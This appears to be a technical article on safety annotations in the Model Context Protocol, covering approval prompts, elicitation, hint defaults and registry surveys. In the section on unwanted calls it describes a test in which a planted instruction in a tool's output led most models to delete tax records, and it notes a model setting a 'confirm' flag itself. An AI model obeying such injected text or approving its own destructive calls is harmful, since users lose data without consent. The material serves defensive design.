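# Secure defaults for tool-safety annotations in agent-tool protocols

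## How an agent's tool call is made and who can stop it

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a program built around a model that treats some of that text as commands to run software tools, carries them out and feeds the results back to the model. This lets the model search a mailbox, change a database or delete a file on the user's behalf. A tool's author can attach tool-safety annotations to it, which are true-or-false statements such as "this tool only reads data" or "this tool may destroy data". An application can use them to decide whether to run the tool at once or ask a person first.

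The most widely used annotations of this kind are in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Its main software libraries get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The four true-or-false annotations are called "hints" in MCP.

The standard divides the work between a host and a server. The host is the application the user works in, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls. A server is a program that offers tools and carries out the calls, either on the user's machine or as a remote service. A tool is one function on a server, such as one that deletes a note. Inside the host, a connector called a client handles the messages to each server, though "client" in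 the specification often means the whole application. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for user consent and security policy. The full conversation stays with the host, and each server receives only the information it needs.

### From the request to the deleted note

Suppose a user types "delete the note titled old draft". Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, gave this task to seven hosts and agent toolkits, which they connected to a small test server with a tool named `delete_note`. Before the model can use such a tool, the host asks the server for a list of what it offers, and the server returns a definition of each tool. A definition for this one could look as follows:

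```json
{
  "name": "delete_note",
  "description": "Permanently delete the note with this title.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "title": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["title"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The description is ordinary prose that helps the model choose a tool. The input format, written in a standard notation called JSON Schema, requires one text field, the title. The optional hints at the end are claims that this tool changes data, may destroy it, does no further damage if someone repeats the same call, and acts only within the notes store.

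The call then runs in this order:

1. The host gives the model the user's sentence together with the tool definitions.
2. The model returns a tool call, which consists of the name `delete_note` and the argument `"title": "old draft"`. The note is still intact, because so far the call is only text inside the host.
3. The host forwards the call to the server in a message of type `tools/call`.
4. The server runs its deletion code and the note is gone.
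5. The server sends back a result, the host passes it to the model, and the model writes a reply to the user.

The call proceeds without waiting for a person unless someone has built in a pause. The host can pause before forwarding the call, and the server can pause after receiving it but before running the deletion code.

### Calls the user did not want

In the example, the user asked for the deletion. A pause is worthwhile when the user has not requested the action. Yao and colleagues name two ways a model can come to make an unrequested call.

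The model can misread the task. A user who writes "clear out my old drafts" may mean three abandoned notes, while the model takes the phrase to cover everything with "draft" in the title. No attacker is involved, and the model's reading may even be reasonable.

The other is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has placed in a web page, an email or a calendar event, as the MCP project's blog post on annotations explains (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Yao and colleagues tested a small case of this with the same note. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete "old draft". The read-only listing tool returned the titles followed by a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. In one version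 the instruction was disguised as a note from the account's owner, and in another as an error message. Four of the five low-cost models they tried deleted the tax records in at least some runs.

Hints are fixed labels on a tool, useful to a host that reads them and asks the user before running the tool. They don't protect the model itself, because marking a tool `destructiveHint: true` doesn't make a planted instruction any less persuasive to the model.

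### The host's prompt and the server's question

An approval prompt is a question from the host that a person must answer before the host forwards a tool call. In an example from the blog post on annotations, a user asks an agent to clean up old files, the agent tries to call a `delete_file` tool, and the host shows a dialog listing the files before any are deleted. In the notes test, Crush and Codex CLI, two coding agents that run in a terminal, showed such a dialog when a user was present, and cancelling it kept the call from reaching the server. The other five, a coding agent called opencode and four toolkits for building agents, deleted the note without a prompt, although the tool carried its annotation.

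A server can also send the user a question through the host, which MCP calls elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes it as a general way to gather information. A server might use it to confirm a deletion ("Delete 'old draft'?"), to collect a missing username, or to send the user to a web page to enter a password. The user can accept, decline or cancel. Declining is an explicit no, while cancelling covers cases where the user made no choice, such as a closed window or a page that failed to load. A server that guards a deletion this way would have to treat only acceptance as permission.

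Elicitation depends on the host's cooperation. A host that supports elicitation must declare this on each request, and a server must not send a question to a host that hasn't. The host's report is also the server's only evidence that a person clicked "accept".

Until July 2026, the server sent its question while the original call stayed open (Körbächer, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, 2026). The 28 July revision replaced this with a retry (Model Context Protocol, *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, 2026). The server now answers the first `delete_note` call with an `input_required` result that contains the question, which ends the first exchange. The host shows the question, collects the answer and sends the same call again with the answer attached. The server can then delete the note or leave it alone.

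The change was made mostly for engineering reasons. Each request now carries everything the server needs, so any copy of a server can handle it and no connection has to stay open while the user decides. The change may also lead more tools to ask for confirmation. Supabase, a database company whose MCP server keeps no memory between requests, had found elicitation hard to offer. Its head of product said in the release announcement that the new form lets its tools confirm before running a query that would delete data. For hosts on older versions, MCP's Ruby library converts the question back into the old form by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*.

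A server must not assume that the host will retry the call. If the server's author has put the confirmation question before the deletion code, the note stays in place when no retry arrives. The author also has to make sure that the answer belongs to the right call. The server can give the host an opaque string, `requestState`, to return with the retry, and it must treat the returned string as something an attacker could have altered. The specification recommends tying the string to the user, a short expiry time and the details of the original request. Without those request details, a yes to deleting "old draft" might authorise the deletion of another note.

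As a simpler safeguard, some server authors add an argument such as `confirm`, which must be true before the tool will act. But the model fills in the arguments. When Yao and colleagues gave their test tool such a flag, the model set it without prompting anyone for approval, and they do not count these flags as human approval. A few servers do request human approval outside the protocol, for example through a separate web page.

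### What the server cannot see

When a `delete_note` call arrives, the server cannot determine whether a person has already approved it. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists the protocol data a host attaches to a request: the protocol version, the features the host supports, and optionally the host's name and version, a logging level and some tracing codes. None of these fields indicates approval. The host's name is not reliable evidence of approval either, because the host supplies it and the protocol does not verify it. The specification advises against using the name for security decisions or to change a server's behaviour.

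The server's author therefore has to guess whether the host will ask the user to confirm a tool call. If the guess is wrong, the user is asked either twice or not at all. Yao and colleagues found a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". However, 32 of the 41 open-source hosts and toolkits in their study had no approval step in a default setup.

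They propose a new declaration in which a host would state that it obtains human approval, so that a server could skip its own question when it was redundant. The declaration would still be the host's claim about itself, and it would help where both sides are honest, as their study assumes. If the server's author is dishonest, only the host's prompt helps, because the server's question (elicitation) comes after the call has reached code that the author controls.

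### SHOULD and MUST

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that a person who can refuse tool calls "SHOULD always" be in the loop. It is firmer about annotations, stating that hosts "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted" unless they come from trusted servers.

The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification adopts BCP 14, the convention internet standards use to grade requirements with capitalized words. A MUST is absolute, and software that breaks one does not conform. A SHOULD is a strong recommendation that an implementer may depart from for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. A host whose developers have such a reason can therefore run every tool call without asking the user and still conform to MCP. But a host breaks a MUST if it skips its prompt merely because an unknown server marked a tool read-only.

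Under BCP 14, words such as MUST have their defined force only in capitals. A stricter sentence in the same overview, that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", uses lower case, so it does not formally require a prompt before every call. The overview also acknowledges that MCP cannot enforce principles of this kind at the protocol level.

The MUST on hints limits only which hints a host may trust, so a host that ignores all hints and never prompts the user still complies. The specification also lets each host decide which servers to trust. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol kept the wording of both rules from the previous revision's tools page.

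### When nobody can answer

Any check that relies on a person needs a rule for when it cannot reach one. The host may not support elicitation, or the agent may be running unattended overnight. The check can then either fail open, which lets the action proceed, or fail closed, which refuses it.

Yao and colleagues describe a fail-open case from MCP's official registry, a database server whose tool for deleting an entire database asks the user through elicitation but goes ahead if the host does not support it. In their default settings, the coding assistant Cline and the chat application LibreChat neither relay such questions nor show a prompt of their own, so the tool deletes the database without asking anyone. One variant of the notes server instead refuses the call if the host has not declared support for elicitation. Four of the hosts in the test had not, so the server refused their calls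 and the note was not deleted.

Hosts also have to either refuse or allow calls when running without an interactive user. Codex CLI refused the deletion in this case because no one could approve it. Crush prompts when a user is present but otherwise approves calls automatically.

The specification does not settle whether a server should proceed or refuse, as Yao and colleagues point out. It requires a server to handle a declined or failed question somehow, and to return error -32021 when a call requires a feature that the host has not declared. But the server's author decides whether deleting a note *requires* a confirmation, and an author who considers the question a courtesy can let the server proceed without it. The drawback of refusing is that the server cannot see the host's prompt, so a server that fails closed will also reject a deletion that the user has just approved in the host's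 own dialog.

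## What the four safety hints say about a tool

A host that can pause tool calls has to choose which ones to pause. If it paused them all, the user would have to approve every search and file listing. The four hints let a server's author supply some of the information for this choice. The MCP schema, the formal description of the protocol's messages, defines them in only a few lines.

The table below follows the wording of the Model Context Protocol's schema reference. The schema describes only what true means for `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint`, so their false entries give the logical opposite. The last column comes from examples in the protocol's blog post on annotations.

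| Hint | If true | If false | Example of a host's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool "does not modify its environment" | The tool may modify its environment | If true, skip the approval prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool "may perform destructive updates" | The tool "performs only additive updates" | If true, show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has "no additional effect" | Repeating a call may have a further effect | If true, retry after a failure |
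| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities | The tool works in a closed domain | If true, check the output for untrusted content |

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, while turning it up by one degree is not. The schema's example of an open-world tool is web search, and its example of a closed-world tool is one that serves as the model's memory.

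Each hint has one value that marks a tool as lower-risk: true for `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint`, false for `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint`. A developer who reads "true" as "safe" for every hint will get two of the four backwards. The lower-risk values are also harder to get right, because each must hold for every call the tool could receive. A single call that changes a file makes `readOnlyHint: true` wrong. The opposite values mean only that something may happen, so an unsure author can use them without making a false statement, though this will cause some needless prompts. They are also the schema's defaults.

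Some documentation defines a false value as "does" rather than "may". Akka's *Enum Class ToolAnnotation*, part of the documentation for a Java development kit, gives each value its own name and defines the opposite of read-only as "The tool does modify its environment". Under that definition, neither value would fit a tool that runs any database query the model writes, since some queries change data and others don't. Reading false as "may modify" covers such a tool.

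The read-only, destructive and idempotent hints mostly help a host decide whether to ask the user before a call. `openWorldHint` also matters after the call, because text from outside may contain a prompt injection. A host could let a web search run without asking and then ask before any later call that sends data out. What counts as outside depends on where the server runs. According to the Model Context Protocol blog post, "external" might mean beyond the company's network in one deployment and beyond the user's own machine in another. The post recommends treating anything that counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

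Two other kinds of label are easy to confuse with the hints, but neither indicates whether a tool is safe to run. The annotations object has a fifth field, `title`, which is only a display name. MCP also uses the word "annotations" for labels on content, such as a file or a tool's result, that record the content's intended audience, its priority and when it last changed.

### When the destructive and idempotent hints apply

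In the schema, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false. A tool that changes nothing cannot make destructive updates, and calling it again has no additional effect. `openWorldHint` applies either way, since a read-only tool can still read from the outside world. PAIML's *Type-Safe Tool Annotations*, a guide to building MCP servers in Rust, includes an example tool that fetches a stock price from a market data service and is labeled both read-only and open-world.

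Four true-or-false hints allow 16 combinations but only ten distinct descriptions of a tool. The eight combinations with `readOnlyHint: true` amount to two descriptions, because only `openWorldHint` still distinguishes them. The other eight, for tools that may change something, are all distinct.

A host therefore has to check `readOnlyHint` first. If it checked only `destructiveHint`, it would treat a search tool annotated only with `readOnlyHint: true` as destructive, because the schema's default for the missing hint is true. A tool's author can guard against such hosts by also sending `destructiveHint: false`, which is redundant but harmless.

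A server may also send `readOnlyHint: true` together with `destructiveHint: true`. Under the schema, the tool is then read-only and `destructiveHint` has no meaning. But an author is unlikely to choose this pair on purpose, so one of the values is probably a mistake, and the host cannot tell which. It is safer for the host to ask the user, since an extra prompt does less harm than the data loss that could follow from trusting the wrong value.

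### Distinctions that the names can blur

The schema contrasts destructive updates with additive ones, so a tool is destructive if a call removes or replaces something that was there before. A tool that corrects the spelling of a customer's name is destructive in this sense because it replaces the old spelling, even though anyone could type the old name back in. The schema does not mention undoing, but people often call an action destructive when it is hard to undo, which would include sending a message or making a payment. HasMCP, a vendor of MCP software, explains the hint this way in its glossary, which lists "significant, irreversible side effects" among the signs of a destructive tool.

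Additive changes can also do harm. A tool that gives a stranger access to a shared folder only adds an entry to a list of permissions. A tool that rents cloud servers only adds machines and the charges for them. `destructiveHint: false` is correct for both, so a host whose developers took it to mean "safe" would run them without asking the user.

`idempotentHint` describes only the effect of repeating a call, so an idempotent tool can still do damage the first time. The documentation for the MCP server toolkit from Nuxt, a web framework, sets both `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` to true for a `delete-user` tool, explaining that deleting the same user twice has no additional effect. PAIML labels a record-deletion tool the same way, with the comment "Safe to retry". Retrying is safe, but the first deletion may still deserve a confirmation prompt. HTTP, the protocol of the web, has long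 treated the safety of a request and the safety of repeating it as separate properties.

The open-world hint describes what a tool can reach, and a closed domain can contain hostile text that someone put there earlier. In the notes test by Yao and colleagues, the planted instruction to delete the tax records came from a notes store, which is about as closed as the schema's memory tool. A more ordinary example is a company's support tickets, which customers write but which sit in an internal database. An open-world tool such as the stock price lookup, meanwhile, may draw on a reliable source. A host that checked only the output of open-world tools would check the stock price but not the support tickets.

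### Five hard cases

The definitions are easy to apply to most simple tools, but they fit others badly. The table gives the values that a literal reading supports in five awkward cases. "n/a" means that the hint has no meaning in that case under the schema.

| Case | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search of the user's own files that also writes a log entry | Unclear | False or n/a | False or n/a | False |
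| Fetching a web page at an address that contains private data | True | n/a | n/a | True |
| Sending an email | False | False | False | True |
| Overwriting a local file under version control | False | True | True | False |
| Deleting the same record twice from an internal database | False | True | True | False |

Whether a search tool that writes a log is read-only depends on the meaning of "its environment", which the schema does not define. If the log is part of the environment, the tool is additive rather than read-only, and it is not idempotent, because every repeat adds a line. If the log is private to the server, the tool is read-only. Under the first, stricter reading, no tool could be labeled read-only if its server records requests, and hosts would have to prompt the user for many harmless searches. A workable rule is to treat a tool as read-only if nobody other than the server's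 operator would notice or rely on the changes it makes. Under this rule, a search that writes a diagnostic log is read-only, but a mail search that marks messages as read is not, because the user may depend on the unread marks to find new mail.

A tool that fetches web pages can leak private data even when it is correctly marked `readOnlyHint: true`. The hint fits because retrieving a page changes nothing on the user's side. But the request sends the URL to whoever runs the site, and a planted instruction could lead the model to put the user's tax number in that URL. `openWorldHint: true` indicates that the tool contacts an outside party, but it does not distinguish fetching data from sending data out.

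Model Context Protocol addresses this risk outside the hints, by recommending on its tools page that hosts show the user a tool's inputs before the call to avoid malicious or accidental leaks. A host that skips the prompt for read-only tools may remove the user's only chance to see the address. The schema also doesn't specify whether a remote website counts as part of the tool's environment. Opening a link that unsubscribes the user or confirms an order changes something on that site, even if the tool's author thought of the tool as a way to read pages.

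Sending an email adds a message to the recipient's inbox and a copy to the sender's outbox. It doesn't remove or replace anything, so `destructiveHint: false` is accurate, and a host that warns only about destructive tools will show no warning. None of the four hints indicates that the user can't recall the message. An author who wants users to see a prompt might send `destructiveHint: true` anyway, which is cautious but misdescribes what the tool does.

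A host can still identify the email tool by combining two hints, because the tool is not read-only and reaches the open world. A prompt for every tool with that combination would cover most messages, public posts and payments. The destructive hint is also ambiguous for payments, because a transfer both adds an entry to a ledger and replaces the old balance with a lower one, and the schema has no rule for which change determines the hint.

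Overwriting a file under version control is a destructive update because it replaces the file's content. The user can often recover the old content from the version history, but any edits not yet saved there are lost. A tool developer could argue that the environment is the whole project, where a new version only adds to the history. That argument is fair if the tool always saves the current version before it writes, but poor if the tool leaves saving to the user.

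When an agent deletes the same record twice, the second call often returns an error because the record is gone. The tool is still idempotent, because the definition concerns its effect on the environment, not its reply. Whether a delete tool is idempotent depends more on how its arguments identify the record. Deleting record number 4817 is idempotent if the server never reuses a number. The `delete_note` tool identifies a note by its title, so if two notes are titled "old draft" and the server deletes the first match, each call will remove one of them.

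Even unique titles do not fully solve the problem, because the user might create a new note called "old draft" between the two calls, and the second call would delete it. Similarly, if a colleague edited the file between two identical writes, the second write would erase the edit. The schema does not address changes that other people or programs make between calls.

### The revisions of March 2025 and July 2026

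The specification's 26 March 2025 revision added the hints. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, the AI company that released MCP in November 2024, wrote the proposal. Reviewers asked what a host could do with a statement it had no reason to trust, and Model Context Protocol describes the outcome as a compromise in which every field became a "hint". *Class ToolAnnotations*, an early edition of Model Context Protocol's reference for the MCP C# library, already defined `destructiveHint` in the same words as the schema reference.

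The maintainers have kept the set small on purpose. They moved a proposed `taskHint`, which concerned running a tool as a long background task, into a separate part of the tool definition because it did not describe the tool's behaviour. By March 2026, contributors had filed five proposals for new annotations or closely related features, including `secretHint` and `unsafeOutputHint`. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the differences between the July 2026 revision and its predecessor, includes none of the five and no changes to the four existing hints.

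### Why idempotence matters more since July 2026

The July revision did not change the definition of `idempotentHint`, but it made repeated calls more common. One cause is the new form of elicitation, in which the host resends the whole call with the user's answer. Model Context Protocol treats the two calls as independent requests and requires a different ID for each.

The second call can repeat work that the tool did before asking its question. Suppose a `close_account` tool emails the customer a farewell message and then asks whether to delete the old invoices too. Under the earlier design, the tool's code could pause at the question and then continue, so the customer received one email. If the author moves the code to the new design without reordering it, the first call sends the email and the retry sends it again. The server may also respond to the retry with another question, so a tool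 that asks two questions one after the other receives three calls. The author can prevent duplicates by having the tool ask all its questions before it acts, or record finished steps in `requestState`, the string that the host returns with each retry.

The host has to send this kind of retry whatever the value of `idempotentHint`, because the repeated call delivers the answer. According to Model Context Protocol, MCP's Ruby library repeats the call automatically once the host's developer has registered a function that handles the questions. The server's author is responsible for making sure that everything before the question can safely run twice, even if the tool as a whole is not idempotent.

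The other cause is a broken connection. The protocol used to let a host resume an interrupted response from a server it reached over the web and collect the missed messages, but the July revision removed this feature. According to Model Context Protocol, a break now loses the request in progress, and the host must issue it again as a new request with a new number. The host cannot detect whether the server had already acted when the connection failed. Repeating a call that deletes record 4817 does no harm, but repeating a payment may charge the user twice.

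Here `idempotentHint` helps a host decide whether to retry. If the host accepts a true value, it can retry at once. Otherwise, it can first check what happened or ask the user. The list of changes makes no exception for tools that are not idempotent. The more sensible reading is that its rule governs how to retry, which requires a new request because the old one can no longer resume. However, a host's developer could read it as an instruction to repeat every lost payment.

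In May, two months before the revision, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". The protocol leaves it to JSON-RPC, the message format MCP builds on, and to message queues. In practice, the responsibility falls on client-side developers, and the NSA expects that they may handle it badly or overlook it. JSON-RPC's request numbers can't be used to detect repeated requests, because each retry gets a new number.

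The NSA's warning appears in a passage on session security that is mainly about attackers who replay valid messages, and the document does not discuss `idempotentHint` or elicitation. Its advice is still useful against accidental repeats. The agency recommends including an expiry time and replay-detection data in messages, and using cryptographic signatures to tie each request to its time and context.

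The July specification includes similar protections for `requestState`, but according to Model Context Protocol, they do not guarantee single use. Suppose the user accepts a bank transfer, the host sends the retry, and the connection breaks before the result arrives. If the host sends the retry again, both requests carry a valid acceptance for the right user and the right transfer. A server that must honour an acceptance only once has to enforce this itself. It can put a unique identifier in `requestState`, record it when the transfer goes through, and refuse any later request that carries it. But all copies of the server then need access to the same record, and one purpose of the new design was to let servers ask questions without shared storage.

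When a tool call involves no question, no `requestState` exists to carry the identifier, so the identifier has to be one of the tool's arguments. A payment tool could require an order number and refuse to pay the same order twice. Repeating the call would then have no further effect, and the tool's author could truthfully set `idempotentHint: true`.

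## What a host should assume when a hint is missing

A server may leave out any of the four hints, and many servers send none. The Model Context Protocol schema therefore sets defaults of false for `readOnlyHint`, true for `destructiveHint`, false for `idempotentHint` and true for `openWorldHint`. A tool without annotations counts as one that may change its environment, destroy data, have a further effect if repeated and reach the outside world.

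Each hint defaults to its higher-risk value, so `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint` default to false, while `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` default to true. A developer who assumes every missing hint is false will get the last two wrong.

`readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` matter most for approval prompts. Each can be true, false or missing, which makes nine combinations.

| `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | Effective meaning |
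|---|---|---|
| true | true | Contradictory: read-only under the schema, but the host should ask |
| true | false | Read-only |
| true | omitted | Read-only |
| false | true | May destroy data |
| false | false | May change things, but only by adding |
| false | omitted | May destroy data, by default |
| omitted | true | May destroy data |
| omitted | false | May change things, but only by adding |
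| omitted | omitted | May destroy data, by default |

Leaving out `readOnlyHint` has the same effect as sending false, but leaving out `destructiveHint` has the same effect as sending true. An author who sends only `readOnlyHint: false` has therefore described a tool that may destroy data, perhaps without realising it.

### How a host loses the default

In the interface definition that Model Context Protocol published, the defaults are comments beside the fields. A comment does nothing when the program runs, so the host's developer has to write code that supplies the missing value. A natural first attempt in JavaScript looks like this:

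```js
if (tool.annotations?.destructiveHint) {
  await askUser(tool);
}
```

This code looks like a direct translation of "ask before running a destructive tool", and it works when the server sends `true`. When the server omits the hint, the expression is `undefined`, which JavaScript treats as false in a condition, so the tool runs without a prompt. The code gets both "by default" rows in the table wrong. If the `delete_note` tool had come without hints, this host would have deleted the note without asking. Comparing the hint with `=== true` has the same flaw.

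A correct test supplies the default but still lets read-only tools through:

```js
function mayDestroy(tool) {
  const a = tool.annotations ?? {};
  if (a.destructiveHint === true) return true;
  if (a.readOnlyHint === true) return false;
  return a.destructiveHint !== false;
}
```

The first check catches every explicit warning, including the one in the contradictory pair. The second lets read-only tools through. The last line treats any remaining tool as destructive unless its author sent an explicit false. A malformed value, such as the string "false" instead of the boolean, also triggers a prompt. The function is suitable only for trusted servers.

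A host can make the same mistake with `openWorldHint`. If it checks a tool's output for planted instructions only when this hint is true, it will skip the check for every tool that lacks the hint.

Common explanations of the hints make the error more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises hosts to require explicit confirmation if `destructiveHint` is true, but its section on annotations gives no defaults. The Model Context Protocol's blog post gives the defaults, but its table of example host behaviour pairs `destructiveHint: true` with a warning and has no row for a missing hint. A developer who worked from that table alone could easily write the faulty test.

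The official libraries preserve the difference between an omitted hint and a false one but leave developers to handle omitted hints. In the Python library, a tool's annotations are `None` if the server sent nothing, according to Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, the reference for its message types. Python treats `None` as false in a condition, so developers can make the same mistake as in JavaScript. The C# library stores each hint as true, false or null, according to Model Context Protocol's documentation. Using such a value directly as a condition doesn't compile in C#, so the developer has to consider null, but the standard method `GetValueOrDefault()` turns null into false. For the PHP library, Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotations* explains what true and false mean for `destructiveHint` and shows null as its initial value, but doesn't mention that the protocol's default is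 true.

Docs.rs' *ToolAnnotations* describes a Rust library that stores the hints as plain true-or-false values, with documented defaults that match MCP's. A host that uses those defaults will prompt correctly, but it can't tell whether a tool's author declared it destructive or declared nothing. It therefore can't tell the user when the author has not described a tool.

### Frameworks that fill in their own values

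A default can also disappear before the tool definition reaches the host, because many authors build servers with a framework that may send hints they never chose.

ToolUniverse, a library of scientific tools from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard Medical School, fills in missing hints with values opposite to MCP's. Its source code sets `readOnlyHint` to true and `destructiveHint` to false unless something overrides them because, according to a code comment, most of the tools are read-only database queries. The only built-in overrides mark tools that combine other tools as neither read-only nor destructive, and the tool that executes Python code as destructive. The code has no fields yet for the other two hints, but a comment outlines future defaults of idempotent and closed-world, which are also the opposite of MCP's.

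These values will usually be right for a catalogue of mostly database queries, and the library's developers know their tools better than a host does. The risk is with tools that don't fit this pattern. If a contributor adds a tool that overwrites a shared dataset and configures no hints, the host receives `readOnlyHint: true` and can't apply the cautious default, because no value is missing.

Partial settings also cause problems, because the code fills in each missing hint separately. If a contributor sets only `readOnlyHint: false` on a tool that deletes records, the library adds `destructiveHint: false`, which marks the tool as purely additive. If the contributor sets only `destructiveHint: true`, the library adds `readOnlyHint: true`, which contradicts it. A host that followed the schema literally would then treat the tool as read-only and ignore the one hint the contributor chose. The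 code shows only that such errors are possible. Finding out whether any tool in the catalogue is mislabelled would require checking the tools themselves.

lvlup-sw's *MCP Integration* documents a C# framework in which each tool starts with all four hints set to false. Four falses may look neutral, but they assert that the tool only adds things and works in a closed domain. This could change what a host does. Yao and colleagues found that Codex CLI skips its prompt for tools marked non-destructive and closed-world. Under that rule, a tool whose author chose no hints would run without a prompt if the framework sent its four falses, and with a prompt if the framework sent nothing.

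Frameworks can avoid the problem by copying the protocol's values, as PraisonAI's *MCP Tool Annotations Module* does for all four hints, or by leaving the hints out.

Programs that sit between agents and servers must also decide what to assume when a hint is missing. One such program, MCPProxy, sorts tools into read, write and destructive permission levels according to their hints (Dumbris, 2026, *Deep Dive*). If it follows the schema, it should place a tool with no hints in the destructive level.

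### The principle of fail-safe defaults

The argument for cautious defaults is much older than AI agents. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made it for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses a request for access unless a rule allows it.

Part of their reasoning is that a forgotten permission is easier to notice than a forgotten exclusion. A legitimate user who is locked out complains, and the designer can correct the rule. When an exclusion is missing, everything appears to work, and nobody may notice until someone misuses the gap. The two pieces of code above differ in the same way. The faulty test runs the tool unless it finds a reason to ask, whereas the correct one asks unless it finds a reason not to.

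Yao and colleagues invoke the principle for a server that cannot reach the user, which would refuse to act rather than proceed. A host that prompts because of a missing hint does something milder, since the user can still approve the call. But the prompts take up time and attention, and the 1975 principle doesn't determine how many of them are worth showing. The case for treating every unmarked tool as destructive rests on five premises:

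1. A missing hint carries no information about whether the tool is safe.
2. Wrongly treating a tool as safe costs more than wrongly treating it as dangerous.
3. Authors will add hints to spare their users the prompts.
4. Hosts apply the default.
5. Prompts keep their value when there are many of them.

Model Context Protocol acknowledges that hosts vary in how strictly they honour the defaults, and users who see many prompts may stop reading them. The first three premises can be tested largely from the server side by checking which tools have hints and what those tools do.

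### How many tools arrive without hints

The largest count is a census by Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. They found 18,688 distinct servers in a snapshot of MCP's official registry taken on 27 July 2026. They excluded 9,454 that had no remote address and would have had to be installed and run. They asked each of the remaining 9,234 for its list of tools, without logging in or calling any tool. About half, 4,838 servers, returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. For each tool, they recorded each hint as true, false or omitted, so missing hints were counted separately from those explicitly set to false.

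In this census, 26.0% of the tools carried no hints. But one publisher, `pipeworx-io`, supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four hints on every one. Without this publisher, the share with no hints rises to 47.2%. The 47.2% figure is a better guide to how server authors generally behave, while the 26.0% figure describes the tools a host could find in the registry at the time.

Explicit warnings were rare. `destructiveHint` was present on 65.8% of the tools, but mostly alongside `readOnlyHint: true`, which makes it meaningless. It applied on only 12.9% of the tools, and only 3.1% were marked destructive. The last two figures barely change without the dominant publisher (11.7% and 3.2%).

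The schema's default therefore matters far more than the hint itself. Of the tools, 26.0% have no hints and 3.1% are explicitly marked destructive, so at least 29% count as possibly destructive under the schema. Authors marked at most about one in nine of those as destructive. A host with the faulty test would warn about the marked tools and run the others.

The census covers only remote servers. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, studied servers that run on the user's own machine. Afsar drew 400 at random from 7,258 in the registry and tried to start each one once, without repairs or login details. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no hints. In a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, measured with the same program, 41.5% of tools had no hints, so samples chosen for quality can understate how often hints are missing.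 The random sample is also biased, because it excludes 53 servers that needed credentials. Those may include many of the servers that act on a user's accounts.

Popular MCP servers often omit hints too. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, searched GitHub for MCP servers, ranked the results by stars, and screened them by hand to get 100 projects. Only 325 of the 1,856 tools on these servers had an annotations field.

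| Count | Servers | Tools | Share without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov | 4,838 remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same census without its largest publisher | 3,564 remote servers | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Afsar | 195 local servers, drawn at random | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | 100 popular GitHub projects | 1,856 | 82.5% (no annotations field) |

The samples differ too much to average, and the difference between local and remote servers could reflect the servers' age, their authors or the software used to build them. But excluding the one large publisher, roughly half or more of the tools in each sample had no hints.

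### What silence reveals about a tool

Afsar's sample suggests that authors don't selectively leave hints off harmless tools, so a host has little reason to treat a missing hint as even weak evidence of safety. Of the 194 servers that started and offered any tools, 72 annotated every tool and the other 122 annotated none. Afsar puts the upper limit on the share of servers that annotate only some of their tools at 1.53%, with 95% confidence. On the 122 servers without annotations, a host that reads only hints can't distinguish a tool that lists records from one that deletes them.

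This pattern looks more like authors not adopting the feature than authors judging each tool and finding nothing to declare. MCP's own maintainers were slow to add annotations to Everything, the project's example server. In *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, the contributor olaservo (2026) pointed out that only one of its 18 tools had them. In May 2026, 14 months after the hints entered the specification, the project accepted a change that added annotations to all 18.

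Yao and colleagues read the code of servers from the registry and counted a tool as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimate that 70% of such tools have neither a destructive marking nor any confirmation step on the server. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 43% to 88%, but even at the lower end many dangerous tools would come without a warning. The estimate includes some tools wrongly marked "safe" as well as tools with no marking.

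A what-if calculation in the same study comes closer to a comparison. It covers tools that the researchers' search program had flagged as possibly destructive, and assumes that every host asks the user before running any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. In about 5% of pairings between a host and a truly destructive tool, the tool would still run without approval, almost always because it was wrongly marked safe. For flagged tools that turned out to be harmless, the tool would run without approval in about 17% of pairings. Tool authors thus mark harmless tools as safe more often than destructive ones, but the great majority of tools in both groups have no such marking, so a host can infer very little from its absence.

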